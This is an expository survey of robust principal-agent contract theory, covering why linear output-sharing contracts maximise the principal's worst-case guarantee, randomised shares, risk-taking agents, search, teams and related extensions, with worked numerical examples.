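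The new contract consists of a share 1/(1 + λ) and a fixed payment −μ/(1 + λ). The agent receives only the fixed payment when output is 0, so limited liability prevents it from being negative. Removing it leaves the agent's choices unchanged and saves the principal money. The resulting linear contract has a guarantee at least as high as V(w). The linear contract with the best share, found above, therefore gives the highest guarantee of any contract.

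Applying the construction to the bonus of 44.7 raises both the agent's pay and the principal's guarantee. The three points on the graph are (0, 0), (0, 50) and (44.7, 55.3), and the supporting line runs from the origin to the last of them. The corresponding linear contract gives the agent a 44.7% share of output, which pays the same as the bonus for an output of 100 but also pays 22.4 for an output of 50. The agent's expected payoff from working rises from 14.8 to 21.5, so the agent would choose an unknown action only if its expected payoff were at least 21.5. The principal's guarantee rises from 18.3 to 26.6, and lowering the share to 40% raises it to 27.

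Carroll explains the result by what the principal can know about the agent's behaviour. The unknown actions could be almost anything, so she knows only that the agent will not accept less than the known actions offer. To turn this minimum for the agent into a minimum for herself, she needs a linear relationship between their payoffs. A nonlinear contract also relies on such a relationship for its guarantee, but at some outputs it pays the agent less than the relationship allows, which weakens his reason to stay with the known action.

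Other contracts can tie with the best share if the known actions never produce some of the possible outputs. Suppose work still costs the agent 12 but now produces 100 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0. A contract that pays 40 for an output of 100 and nothing for an output of 50 then guarantees the principal 27. Paying 20 for an output of 50, as the 40% share does, would not change that guarantee, because the known action never produces 50.

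Carroll rules out such ties with a *full-support* condition, under which every known action other than doing nothing at no cost gives every output a positive probability. Every optimal contract is then linear, because moving pay up to the supporting line strictly increases the agent's payoff from the known action and therefore the guarantee. The original example satisfies the condition, so its only optimal contract is the 40% share.

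This uniqueness distinguishes Carroll's result from an earlier one by Peter Diamond, who in 1998 analysed an agent with two levels of effort. At each level, the agent could choose any distribution of output with a given mean at the same cost. A linear contract was optimal in that model too, but so were many others. Earlier worst-case results by Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro and by Sylvain Chassang also favoured linear contracts, but measured the principal's profit as a fraction of the available surplus.

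### Which unknown actions matter

The worst case ranges over every set that contains the known actions, however large, but one extra action is enough to produce it. The agent takes only one action, and if it is an unknown one, deleting every other unknown action changes neither the agent's choice nor the principal's payoff. The theorem therefore also holds for a principal who thinks her list is either complete or missing one action.

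The principal also doesn't need to be sure of one particular list. For instance, she may know that the agent has one of two skills but not which one. Carroll shows that linear contracts remain optimal if, for any possible action set and any action she can imagine, the agent might have that action together with some or all of that set. The guarantee then depends on the possible set under which the agent has the least to gain.

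The principal must, however, allow for unknown actions very different from the ones she knows. In the example, work costs 12 and usually produces something, while the action that limits her payoff to 27 under the 40% share costs nothing and fails more than half the time. If the agent's unknown actions all resembled the known ones, the worst point could lie inside the convex region instead of on its edge, and no supporting line would pass through it. Carroll therefore says that one cannot expect the same results when the unknown actions are all "close" to known ones.

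Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Locally robust contracts for moral hazard*, study a principal who is slightly uncertain about how actions translate into output. To guard against this uncertainty, the principal keeps the original contract and refunds a small fraction of the profit to the agent. If the uncertainty has size ε, the principal loses an amount of order √ε. As ε shrinks, this is essentially the best adjustment that doesn't depend on the details of the situation.

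With a 5% refund added to the bonus of 20, the agent receives 2.5 for an output of 50 and 24 for an output of 100. Working is now worth 3.15 to the agent after costs, while a costless action with a 1% chance of producing 100 is worth only 0.24, so the agent keeps working. The principal expects 59.85, or 95% of the original 63. If the unknown actions could be anything, the same contract guarantees her only about 10. She can therefore keep most of a bonus scheme if she is nearly certain of her list of actions, but if she may have missed a very different one, she needs a linear contract that gives the agent a substantial share of output.

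### Removing the other assumptions

Without limited liability, the principal could sell the project to the agent, for 63 in this example. The agent would accept because it can break even by working, and the principal would have 63 whatever the agent then did. No contract can guarantee more, because 63 is the entire surplus if the agent has only the known actions. But the agent would lose 63 plus the cost of the work whenever output was 0.

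The principal sets the fixed part of pay at the lowest permitted level, which need not be zero, and adds the share to it. For example, if the agent can pay the principal up to 10, the best contract is a 40% share minus a fixed 10. This raises the guarantee from 27 to 37, and the agent still expects 8 from working, so it has reason to accept.

Linear sharing can also be optimal without limited liability if the principal must contribute to the project herself. *Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (Carroll and Bolte, 2023) analyses a relationship in which the principal first decides whether to supply a costly input that production requires. A franchisor, for instance, may have to maintain a brand before a franchisee can profit from it. If the principal sold the project outright, she would have no reason to supply the input afterwards. The best contract gives the agent the highest share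 that still makes it worthwhile for the principal to supply the input, and uses a fixed fee to collect the agent's expected gain.

Suppose the input in the example costs the principal 12. At an 80% share, the agent expects 48 from working before the fee, so the agent's expected pay is at least 48. The principal's 20% is then worth at least 12, which covers the input. A fee of 48 guarantees the agent zero and the principal 48. Carroll and Bolte find that linear contracts can stop being optimal if the principal chooses among several inputs and everyone can predict her choice. Linear contracts are optimal again in their model when there is enough uncertainty about the principal's behaviour as well as the agent's.

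Carroll's basic model also assumes that no action has a negative cost, meaning that the agent never enjoys an action for its own sake. He can relax this assumption if the private benefit has a limit. If an unknown action could be worth up to B to the agent apart from pay, the problem is the same as one in which every action costs B more. The best share is then √((c + B)/E[y]), and the guarantee is (√E[y] − √(c + B))², provided that E[y] > c + B. The table applies these formulas to the example.

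| Largest private benefit, B | Best share | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 27 |
| 15 | 60% | 12 |
| 36 | 80% | 3 |
| 63 or more | none helps | 0 |

As the possible private benefit grows, the principal has to give up more of the output to make the known action competitive, and she still ends up with a lower guarantee. At 63, the benefit equals the whole surplus from working, and no contract can guarantee her anything. The same is true if the agent can steal the output, because an output of 100 is worth more than 63 to a thief. A share of reported output is little protection against an agent who gains more by diverting the output than by reporting it. Carroll therefore excludes cases where the agent might be able to take all the output for personal use.

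The last major assumption is that the principal and the agent would agree on the probabilities of output under any given action, even though Carroll's principal does not know which actions the agent has. If they might disagree, an optimistic agent paid 40% of output could be attracted to an action that the principal considers worthless. The pay the agent expects would then no longer guarantee the principal anything.

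Rosenthal (2025), in *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*, studies disagreement in a different setting, where the principal knows the agent's possible effort levels and their costs but not the agent's beliefs about output. When both sides agree on the average output at each effort level, the best contract has the form

w(y) = max(αy + β, 0).

With a negative β, this contract pays nothing up to a threshold and a constant share of any output above it. In one of Rosenthal's examples, output can range from 0 to 160. Low, medium and high effort cost the agent 0, 5 and 20, and the principal believes they produce exactly 40, 80 and 120. The best contract gives the agent all output above 80.

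Under this contract, the agent may choose medium or high effort, depending on its beliefs, but never strictly prefers low effort. The principal expects 80 in either case, since she expects to pay 0 for an output of 80 and 40 for an output of 120. To be sure of high effort, she must offer a share of at least 3/8, which leaves her with 75. If outputs as high as 250 are possible, however, the 3/8 share becomes optimal. The agent may then see a larger chance of a very high output at low effort, so a contract that pays only above a threshold is less reliable.

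Rosenthal identifies broad conditions under which the best contract is fully linear, including some in which the principal and agent disagree about average output. The reason for linearity differs somewhat from Carroll's. In Carroll's model, the agent can choose the distribution of output, and a share of output makes the agent care about its average, as the principal does. Rosenthal's agent chooses only effort, and the contract has to motivate effort cheaply across many possible beliefs. The principal need not want high output, which may only be a signal of something else she values.

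The assumption of risk-neutrality is easier to replace. Carroll reports that nearly the same proof applies if the parties have known utility functions, but the best contract is then affine in utility rather than in money. So if an agent values each extra dollar less than the last, their pay may be a curved function of output.

### What more knowledge or a richer contract can add

The costless gamble that sets the guarantee at 27 may seem too pessimistic an assumption, since people can seldom produce large amounts for free. Carroll therefore lets the principal know a minimum cost for each level of average output. A linear contract is still optimal if this minimum is a convex function, meaning that the minimum cost of an extra unit never falls as average output rises.

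Suppose that producing m on average costs at least m²/500. The known action meets this bound, since 75²/500 = 11.25 and its cost is 12. Under the 40% share, the agent might now choose an unknown action over working only if 0.4m − m²/500 is at least 18, which requires m to be at least 68.4. This raises the guarantee of the 40% share from 27 to 41. The best share falls slightly, to around 35.5%, because the principal no longer needs to guard against actions that produce a lot at no cost.

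In the general version, the principal observes several quantities z₁, …, zₖ, of which output is one, and the minimum cost of an action depends on all their averages. If she knows that high output with few defects is hard to achieve, for instance, the number of defects helps her judge the least that an action could have cost. The best contract is affine in everything she observes:

w(z) = α₁z₁ + … + αₖzₖ + β.

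Pay in this version can be nonlinear in output y. Suppose an action's minimum cost depends on the variance of output as well as its average, because steady results are harder to achieve. The relevant quantities are then y and y², since their averages determine the variance. A contract that is affine in y and y² is quadratic in y. Knowledge of how risk affects the minimum cost can therefore justify a curved contract by the same reasoning.

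Another extension requires the contract to guarantee the agent some minimum expected payoff, for example to match another job offer. Carroll shows that the principal does better to meet this requirement by raising the agent's share than by adding a fixed wage. Suppose the agent in the example needs to expect at least 33. A 40% share is worth 18 to him, so a fixed wage of 15 would make up the difference, but it would reduce the principal's guarantee from 27 to 12. A 60% share also gives the agent 33, and leaves her with a guarantee of 22. The larger share is better for her because it also makes bad unknown actions less tempting to the agent.

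The principal might also hope to benefit from the agent's knowledge. If she could learn the true action set before writing the contract, she could always beat 27 by at least some fixed margin. Suppose she learned that the agent had the costless gamble with a 45% chance of producing 100. She could then offer no pay. The agent would have nothing to gain from any action, so by the tie-breaking convention it would take the gamble, leaving her with an expected 45.

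The principal could try to use the agent's knowledge of the available actions by offering a menu of contracts, since agents with different actions might pick different contracts. Carroll proves that no menu has a higher guarantee than the best single contract. Let w₀ be the contract that an agent with only the known actions would pick from the menu. If w₀ alone had a lower guarantee than the menu, the agent would prefer some extra action under w₀, leaving the principal with less than the menu supposedly guarantees.

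Now suppose the principal offers the whole menu to an agent who has that extra action. The agent will still take the action, which the principal wanted to avoid, and will pick a contract that pays at least as much for it as w₀ does. The action produces the same output as before, so the principal keeps no more than under w₀. The menu therefore fails to deliver its supposed guarantee.

The principal could do better by matching the contract to each action set, so no single set limits every contract to 27. She might therefore be able to raise her guarantee by drawing the contract at random, and Kambhampati and colleagues show that she usually can, using only linear contracts.

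## Drawing the share at random

In the example where work produces 75 on average at a cost of 12, a 40% share guarantees the principal 27. No other single contract guarantees her more, but a lottery over shares can. Carroll expected this and left open what the best lottery looks like and whether menus would help a principal who can randomise.

### Mixing two shares

*Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) showed that the principal gains by randomizing between the best fixed share and a slightly lower one. For example, she could toss a coin and offer the agent 40% on heads and 30% on tails. The agent sees the result before choosing an action.

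Each share has its own worst case. Under the 40% share, it is a costless gamble that produces 45 on average. Under the 30% share, working is worth only 10.5 to the agent, so a costless gamble that produces 35 on average is enough to match it. If an adversary trying to hurt the principal could see the toss before choosing the agent's unknown actions, he would supply the worst gamble for that share, and the principal would get 27 on heads and 24.5 on tails. Her average of 25.75 would be worse than the 27 from a fixed 40% share.

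But the adversary must choose the action set before the toss. If the set contains both gambles, an agent with a 30% share also takes the one that produces 45, since both are free and it pays more. The principal then keeps 31.5 on tails and 27 on heads, or 29.25 on average. The adversary could make the better gamble costly, so that it appeals less to an agent with the lower share, but the gamble would then have to produce more to attract the agent on heads. The principal would gain more on heads than she lost on tails.

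Kambhampati proves that a mixture of this kind beats the best fixed share whenever that share is above zero. In his construction, the principal gains only by sometimes paying the agent less, and worst-case output stays the same. A version of the result holds for risk-averse agents, but limited liability is essential. Without it, the principal could sell the agent the project, and no lottery can improve on that.

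### When the draw comes

In *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (Peng and Tang, 2024), the principal first commits to a lottery over contracts. The adversary, who knows the lottery but not its result, then chooses the action set. The principal then draws a contract, and the agent sees it and picks an action.

Randomizing helps only if the share is drawn after the adversary moves and before the agent acts. If the adversary moves after the draw, it can choose the worst case for the share drawn, so the principal gets an average of fixed-share guarantees, none of which exceeds 27. If a risk-neutral agent has to act before the draw, it treats an even chance of 40% or 30% as a fixed 35% share, which guarantees only about 26.5.

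Kambhampati and colleagues trace the idea to Howard Raiffa's 1961 reply to Daniel Ellsberg, who had studied bets with unknown odds. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person who bets on red may face an urn with no red balls, but one who chooses the colour by tossing a fair coin wins half the time whatever the urn contains, provided nobody changes its contents after the toss.

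The same condition is often reasonable for contracts. A landowner who draws a tenant's share at random just before signing the lease does not change the soil or the tenant's skills. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that randomising should therefore help when the uncertainty is about a physical process, such as which agent the principal has hired or which production methods work. Randomising would not help if a seed dealer could learn the tenant's share and then offer a gamble designed for that share.

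Decision theorists have found a consistent set of axioms for each attitude, so worst-case reasoning alone does not settle whether a lottery offers protection. Kambhampati concludes that the fixed share is still right for a principal who believes the worst case can depend on the result of the draw.

### Straightening every contract in the lottery

Peng and Tang found the best lottery at about the same time as Kambhampati, Juuso Toikka and Rakesh Vohra, and the two groups merged their papers in 2025. The merged paper has two main results. The first is that the principal can replace each contract in any lottery over finitely many contracts with a linear one, keep the probabilities, and get a guarantee at least as high.

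For example, suppose she draws a bonus at random and pays it only for an output of 100. The best such lottery uses bonuses of up to about 56 and guarantees 26.3, which is more than the 18.3 guaranteed by the best fixed bonus but less than the fixed 40% share guarantees. If she replaces each bonus in the lottery with the share that pays the same for an output of 100, the guarantee rises to 36.5.

The proof extends the supporting-line argument for a single contract. An action designed for one contract is available under all the others too, so changing one contract can affect the agent's choices under the rest. Kambhampati and colleagues show that, in some worst case, there is no cycle of contracts in which the action designed for each one tempts the agent under the next. So while any nonlinear contracts remain, at least one of them has an action that tempts the agent under no other nonlinear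 contract. The principal can make that contract linear first, then repeat the process until every contract is linear. The number of contracts never rises, so linear contracts are also best for a principal who wants to draw from only two or three.

### The best distribution of shares

The second result identifies the best lottery. Let U₀(α) again be the most the agent can expect from the known actions under a share α. The highest possible guarantee is

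max over α of U₀(α) / (−ln(1 − α)).

Let ᾱ be the share that achieves this maximum. If ᾱ is above zero, the principal draws a share between 0 and ᾱ, and the probability that it is at most α is

G(α) = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − ᾱ).

To see why this works, let e(α) be the average output of the action the agent chooses under a share α. Raising the share by a tiny amount dα raises the agent's best payoff by e(α)dα. The agent gets at most zero when the share is zero, so adding up these increases gives

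∫₀^ᾱ e(α) dα ≥ U₀(ᾱ).

The principal keeps (1 − α)e(α) when she draws α. Under the distribution G, the probability density of α is 1/(1 − α) divided by −ln(1 − ᾱ). Multiplying the two cancels the factor 1 − α, so her average payoff is

∫₀^ᾱ e(α) dα / (−ln(1 − ᾱ)) ≥ U₀(ᾱ) / (−ln(1 − ᾱ)).

As with a fixed share, the principal uses the agent's minimum payoff to guarantee a minimum payoff for herself. But when the share is random, she uses only the agent's payoff at the highest share, and the lottery spreads the cost of providing that payoff over many lower shares.

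In the example, U₀(α) = 75α − 12 for shares above 16%. The guarantee is highest at ᾱ ≈ 0.51, where it is about 36.8. The average share is about 28%, below the best fixed share of 40%, though the principal draws a share above 40% about 28% of the time.

She can get most of the gain without a continuous range of shares. If she uses only multiples of 10%, the best lottery offers 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% with probabilities of about 15%, 17%, 19%, 22% and 27%. Each probability is inversely proportional to the fraction of output she keeps. This lottery guarantees her 34.2.

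| Scheme | Expected payoff if the agent has only the known actions | Guarantee if the adversary moves before the draw | Guarantee if the adversary moves after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 40% share | 45 | 27 | 27 |
| 40% or 30%, with equal chances | 48.8 | 29.3 | 25.8 |
| Best lottery over multiples of 10% | 40.2 | 34.2 | 19.6 |
| Best lottery over all shares | 36.8 | 36.8 | 17.3 |

The best lottery does worse than the fixed share if the agent has only the known actions, because about a quarter of the time it draws a share below 16%, at which such an agent does nothing. The coin toss between 40% and 30% has a smaller guarantee than the best lottery, but as long as the adversary moves first, it beats the fixed share both in the worst case and when the agent has only the known actions.

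### Where the gain comes from

The lottery can also help the agent. In an example from the merged paper, the principal knows of one action that produces 4 on average at a cost of 1, and another that produces 1.25 at no cost. The best fixed scheme pays the agent essentially nothing and relies on the free action, which guarantees the principal 1.25. A lottery over shares of up to about 62% guarantees the principal 1.530. The agent gains because the lottery almost always gives it a positive share, and the principal gains because the agent sometimes has a reason to take a more productive action.

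Randomising does not help if the free action is good enough. In this example, once the free action produces more than about 1.53, the principal does best by paying nothing. Whenever randomising does not help, paying nothing is the best scheme.

The proportional gain can be arbitrarily large. It grows as the known action's cost approaches its average output, as these figures show for an action that produces 75.

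| Cost of the known action | Guarantee from the best fixed share | Guarantee from the best lottery | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 27 | 36.8 | 1.4 |
| 37.5 | 6.4 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 67.5 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 7.8 |

The ratio of the lottery's guarantee to the fixed share's has no upper limit, but both guarantees shrink as the ratio grows. When the cost is 67.5, the lottery guarantees nearly eight times as much as the fixed share, a difference of only 1.3 on a project that produces 75.

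Peng and Tang extend the idea to a team whose members each receive a share of joint output. The principal makes one random draw that scales everyone's share by the same proportion. This guarantees more than the best scheme with fixed shares, unless that scheme pays nothing.

### Why no contract or menu does better

No single action set holds every contract to 27, but one does hold every contract to 36.8. In this set, the agent can produce 36.8 on average for free, and producing a larger amount x costs

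x − 36.8 − 36.8 × ln(x/36.8).

For instance, producing an average output of 50 costs about 1.9. The known action, which produces 75 at a cost of 12, is at the top of this range.

At output x, the marginal cost of output is 1 − 36.8/x. An agent with share α raises output until this cost equals α, which happens at x = 36.8/(1 − α). The principal keeps a fraction 1 − α of that output, which is 36.8 whatever share she draws.

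A nonlinear contract cannot do better. The agent can always save on costs by mixing an action with a small chance of producing nothing. To prevent this at an average output of x, expected pay must be at least x times the marginal cost of output. That product is x − 36.8, so the principal keeps at most 36.8. Menus do not help either, even if drawn at random, because an agent with this action set will pick some contract from the menu, and no contract leaves the principal with more than 36.8. This answers Carroll's question about menus.

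The principal also does not need to commit to the lottery, provided she still has the same worst case in mind after the draw. Every share she might draw earns her the same amount against this action set, so she has no reason to replace the one she drew. But if she draws 10% and then asks what a fixed 10% share would guarantee, the answer is zero, and she will want to switch to 40%. A principal who reconsiders in this way would need a way to bind herself to the result.

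### Linear contracts without a single best share

Kambhampati and colleagues interpret their results in two ways. One is that the results still support simple contracts, because the agent only ever sees a linear contract and a single number, ᾱ, describes the whole lottery. The other is that randomising adds a new kind of complexity, because the best scheme draws the share from a continuous range.

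The first reading is a convincing defence of linearity, because the first result shows that Carroll's argument for tying the agent's payoff to the principal's does not depend on ruling out lotteries. The second reading matters more for the size of the share, because the formula √(c/E[y]), which gives 40% in the example, is best only for a principal who cannot randomise or does not expect randomising to protect her.

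Kambhampati and colleagues note that the lottery can also describe a population, so a principal with many agents may not need to draw lots for each one. A company could instead give different shares to different salespeople, in proportions that match the lottery's probabilities. The order of moves still matters, because the company would lose the benefit if each salesperson's unknown actions depended on the share. For a principal who cannot tell whether they do, the fixed 40% share has the advantage of guaranteeing 27 either way, while the best lottery guarantees 36.8 if they don't and only 17.3 if they do.

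## How the best scheme changes with what is unknown

The 40% share and the lotteries over shares protect a principal who may have missed some of the agent's actions. A principal who is unsure about something else may need a different share or a nonlinear scheme. In the example where work costs 12 and produces 75 on average, a bonus of 20 for an output of 100 guarantees her nothing if the agent may have unknown actions. If the agent can try one project after another, the same bonus guarantees 63, and no scheme can guarantee more.

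### Knowing only average results

Suppose the principal knows every action the agent can take and what each one costs and produces on average, but not how likely each output is. Dütting and colleagues prove that a linear contract then gives her the highest worst-case payoff. In the example, a 16% share pays the agent 12 on average for working, whatever the probabilities, so the agent works and the principal expects to keep 63.

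A bonus is less dependable. Work that produces 50 half the time and 100 half the time also averages 75. But a bonus of 20 for an output of 100 is then worth only 10 on average to the agent, who stops working. To be sure that the agent works, the principal has to raise the bonus to 24. If work in fact produces 100 three quarters of the time and nothing otherwise, she then pays 18 on average and keeps 57.

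*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) gives a short proof that some linear contract does at least as well in the worst case as any other contract. The proof compares a contract with the straight line between its payments for the lowest and highest outputs. If only those two outputs occur, the contract and the line pay the same on average for every action, so the agent makes the same choice under both. The line gives the principal the same payoff for every distribution, so the original contract's worst case cannot be better than the line's. The principal can then drop any fixed payment, or pay nothing if the line slopes downward.

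Zuo extends the result to several tasks. For example, an employer might measure new customers and renewals, and know how effort affects the average of each. The best contract pays a constant rate for each measure, equal to the agent's marginal cost of that task at the effort the employer wants. The value of the measures to the employer affects the rates only through her choice of effort.

In Diamond's *Managerial Incentives* (1995), the working paper behind his 1998 article, the principal knows average output with and without effort, but the agent can use fair gambles and insurance to choose any distribution of output that keeps the average the same. Suppose the average is 75 with effort and 25 without, and effort costs the agent 12. A 24% share of output is just enough to motivate effort, and it costs the principal 18 on average.

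A bonus of 24 for an output of 100 also costs 18, because the agent gambles everything on reaching 100 and succeeds 75% of the time with effort and 25% without. A payment for an output of 50 is useless, since the agent can produce exactly 50 half the time whether or not he makes an effort. Diamond proves that no scheme is cheaper than the linear one, though others can cost the same.

His other argument applies to managers whose decisions matter much more than the cost of their effort. In a firm with profits in the billions, a payment in the millions may be enough to motivate effort. A non-proportional scheme may motivate effort more cheaply, but it distorts the manager's choice of strategy. The loss from that distortion grows with the firm's profits, while the saving depends only on the cost of effort. As this cost becomes small relative to profits, the best scheme approaches a proportional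 one. The argument requires the manager to have as many independent choices as the principal has payments to set. Otherwise, the principal could adjust some payments to save money without affecting the manager's strategy.

### An agent who can add risk

*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies an agent who can add risk but, unlike Diamond's agent, cannot reduce it. The agent works, privately sees a provisional output, and can then exchange it for any gamble with the same average, at no cost. A fund manager who moves into riskier assets late in the year does something similar. The principal knows how effort affects output but cannot see the gambling.

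If an agent gets a bonus of 20 for an output of 100 and has a provisional output of 50, the agent can take a gamble with equal chances of ending at 0 or 100, for an expected bonus of 10. The principal could instead pay 10 for an output of 50, which would remove the reason to gamble and cost her no more. The same applies wherever pay curves upward as output rises, so the principal loses nothing by ruling out such schemes if the agent is risk-neutral.

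With limited liability, the principal would like to concentrate pay on the highest outputs, because they are the best evidence of effort. Because the agent could respond by gambling, she cannot do this over any range of outputs, and she uses linear pay instead. Linear pay is optimal whatever her attitude to risk, and it is the only optimal scheme if she is risk-averse.

If the agent is risk-averse, his utility must not curve upward as output rises, though his pay in cash still can. Suppose his utility is the square root of his pay, and the contract pays nothing for an output of 0, 25 for an output of 50, and 100 for an output of 100. A coin toss between outputs of 0 and 100 gives him an average utility of 5, the same as a sure output of 50, so he gains nothing by gambling. Barron and colleagues find that in many cases the best scheme makes utility rise in a straight line up to some output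 and more slowly above it. Above that output, the usual balance between motivating and insuring the agent already gives him no reason to gamble.

Carroll's principal cannot rely on a scheme of this kind. An agent whose utility levels off at high outputs gains from safer actions, and some of the unknown actions might be safer but less productive. The best contract in Carroll's model is therefore linear in utility throughout.

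Gambling may also cost the agent something, say 0.001 times the variance of the gamble, so that a coin toss between 0 and 100 costs 2.5. The best contract then adds 0.001y² to linear pay, where y is output. With this term, the coin toss pays the agent 2.5 more on average than a sure output of 50, which just offsets its cost. Pay can therefore curve upward by this much without encouraging gambling, and the best contract becomes closer to linear as the cost of gambling falls.

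Linear pay is expensive if the agent can gamble on very bad outputs. If output could fall to −100, a contract with a slope of 16% would have to set pay at zero there, and the agent would expect 28 for working instead of 12. As the worst possible output falls further, the principal asks for less effort.

The same reasoning applies to an agent who can move output between dates. A salesperson paid every day by the same rule will bunch sales into a few days if pay curves upward and spread them out if it curves downward. The fraction of days at each level of sales serves as a probability, and linear pay is again optimal.

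### An agent who sees a shock before working

Output in Carroll and Meng's model is effort plus a random shock, and the principal knows only that the shock averages zero and cannot fall below a certain level. Suppose effort x costs x²/200 and the shock is never below −20. The best contract pays nothing for output up to 20 and 80% of any output above that. The agent chooses an effort of 80 after every shock, because the marginal cost of effort is then 0.8. Output therefore averages 80 and pay averages 48, so the principal keeps an average of 32 whatever the distribution of the shock.

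A contract that is linear from the lowest possible output, −20, does much worse. The best such contract has a slope of 40% and guarantees her 16. It pays for outputs that only a slacking agent would produce, which makes slacking more attractive after a bad shock. Under the better contract, the agent never produces less than 60, so payments for lower outputs only have to be low enough to discourage slacking, and several schemes do equally well.

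To show that no contract guarantees more than 32, Carroll and Meng find an exponential distribution, starting at −20, that makes the trade-off between effort and pay the same after every shock. Asking for constant effort is then optimal.

If the shocks also have a known upper limit, the principal does better by asking for more effort after better shocks. Asking for more effort after one shock normally raises what she must pay after every better one, but no shock is better than the best possible one, so asking for more effort there doesn't raise her other payments. If there is no lower limit, she cannot guarantee herself any profit. Carroll and Meng accept that their case for constant incentives depends on a very specific combination of assumptions.

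### An agent who can keep searching

In Carroll's model, the agent takes a single action. *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) changes only this part. Its agent examines projects one at a time, pays a cost to learn what each one yields, stops when he likes and hands over one result. The principal knows one project but not the others. An investor who funds a company to test possible drugs is in a similar position.

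Suppose the known project has the same cost and output probabilities as work in the earlier example, including a 60% chance of an output of 100. The best contract then resembles a debt, in which the principal keeps the first 80 of output and the agent keeps anything above that. Under the known project, the agent therefore gets a bonus of 20 when output is 100.

The debt level is the known project's *index*, a measure introduced by the economist Martin Weitzman. It is the number r at which the average excess over r just covers the cost of examining the project:

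E[max(y − r, 0)] = c.

Here 0.6 × (100 − 80) = 12, so the index is 80.

If the agent has no projects besides the known one, he breaks even by examining it, and the principal gets the whole surplus of 63. If he has others, he will skip the known project only after finding one that yields more than 80, since he is paid only above that level. The principal then keeps 80. Her expected payoff is therefore at least 63. No lottery or menu can guarantee more, because the known project may be the only one.

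The free gamble that ruins this bonus in Carroll's model does no harm here, because the agent can try it and still examine the known project if it fails. He is indifferent about examining the project at that point, but a slightly more generous contract would give him a reason to do it.

The danger to the principal is now a safe, mediocre project. Under a 40% share, a free project that is certain to yield slightly more than 50 pays the agent slightly more than 20. Examining the known project is then no longer worth its cost of 12, so he stops, and the principal gets about 30. The best linear contract gives the agent a share of about 45% and guarantees the principal only about 31.

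Durandard and colleagues show that a contract is optimal if and only if it pays 12 on average for the known project and never pays more than the amount by which output exceeds 63. For instance, a contract that pays two thirds of the portion of output above 70 meets both requirements. If the principal knows several projects, the best contract is harder to find exactly, but it still pays nothing for low outputs.

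### Two conditions behind linear pay

Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, look for what the models with linear solutions have in common. They replace the agent with a counterparty, which may be a whole organisation, and consider which distributions of output the principal thinks possible under each contract. If these distributions satisfy two conditions, no contract has a higher guarantee than the linear ones.

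The first condition, *Richness*, is that if one distribution is possible under a contract, so is any other with the same average output and at least as much average pay. The principal must therefore expect the counterparty to get as much pay as it can for any given average output.

The second condition, *Responsiveness*, applies when a new contract pays at least as much as the old one for every distribution that was possible under the old one. Any distribution that was impossible must then remain impossible unless the new contract pays more for it than the old one did.

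The proof replaces a contract with a linear one. Under Richness, the original contract's worst case is the lowest average output it may lead to, combined with the most it could pay for that average. The linear contract pays the same amount for that average. For any higher average, it pays at least the most the original could pay, and for any lower average, it pays no more than that. By Responsiveness, the counterparty will not switch to a lower average, so the principal's guarantee does not fall.

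Richness is not sufficient because it describes what may happen under each contract separately and does not limit how the counterparty's behaviour may change when the principal switches to a linear contract.

The gambling and search models do not satisfy Richness. In the gambling model, the agent can only add risk, so he cannot move to a safer distribution that would pay him more. In the search model, a free project that is certain to yield 60 can end the search under a 40% share. A free gamble with a 60% chance of yielding 100 has the same average, but if it fails, the agent goes on to the known project. Walton and Carroll also find that concave contracts are optimal under a weaker form of Richness.

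Responsiveness can fail when a principal pays a supervisor, who in turn pays a worker. Linear contracts are optimal if the supervisor knows everything the worker can do, or if the supervisor may know more than the principal. They may not be optimal if the principal is certain that the supervisor knows no more than the principal does and, like the principal, plans for the worst case.

Suppose the principal and the supervisor both know that the worker can produce 75 at a cost of 32 or 105 at a cost of 50. The best linear contract gives the supervisor two thirds of output and guarantees the principal 5. The supervisor receives 50 for the lower output and 70 for the higher one. Using Carroll's formula, she chooses the lower output because √50 − √32 (about 1.41) is greater than √70 − √50 (about 1.30). She then passes on 80% of her pay to the worker.

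If the principal pays 70 for an output of 105 and nothing for 75, the supervisor aims for the higher output and passes on about 85% of the payment to the worker. The stronger incentive makes bad unknown actions less tempting to the worker, and the principal's guarantee rises to 5.42. Responsiveness fails because moving from this contract to the two-thirds share only adds payments, yet it changes the supervisor's aim and so allows worse results.

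A contract that pays only for 105 does not work on a supervisor who may know other actions. She might know one that produces 105 with some probability and otherwise nothing, and the contract would not steer her away from it.

The gain of 0.42 is small, but Walton and Carroll prove a general result. Under a stronger form of Richness, if Responsiveness fails between two contracts, then some nonlinear contract beats every linear one for at least some values that the principal might attach to the outputs. The proof leaves out contracts that could never be optimal.

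### Teams

Dai and Toikka extended Carroll's model to teams, and Durandard and colleagues list their paper among those in which linear contracts are typically optimal. Suppose worker i receives a share αᵢ of joint output and bears a cost cᵢ. A change in one worker's action then benefits that worker exactly when it raises

E[y] − Σ cᵢ/αᵢ.

Zuo uses the same expression, called a *potential*, to study teams. If the workers choose the actions that maximize the potential, none of them gains by changing only their own action, whatever unknown actions they have. Since costs are never negative, average output is then at least as large as the potential of the known actions.

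Suppose two workers can together produce 75 on average, at a cost of 6 each. If each receives about 28% of output, the principal can expect at least 14.1, provided the team settles on the actions that maximise the potential. With a single agent who bore the whole cost of 12, she could guarantee herself 27. Teams are more expensive to motivate because each worker bears the full cost of his own effort but receives only part of the agents' share.

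Zuo also considers a team that produces nothing unless every worker contributes, where the workers themselves know only the average output of each combination of efforts. If any worker's contract is not affine, nobody working is the only equilibrium that holds under every possible distribution of output. Affine contracts avoid this problem because each worker's expected pay then depends only on average output.

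### Learning from earlier agents

In *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, Liu (2022) lets the principal hire several agents in turn and see which action each one takes. The principal also learns the action's cost and outcome probabilities, which Liu acknowledges is a strong assumption. Her best next step depends on how the agents' possible actions are related.

If the actions available in different periods are unrelated, the principal learns nothing useful and offers the 40% share every time. If new actions can appear but old ones never disappear, she adds each action she sees to her list of known actions, and a linear contract is optimal in every period.

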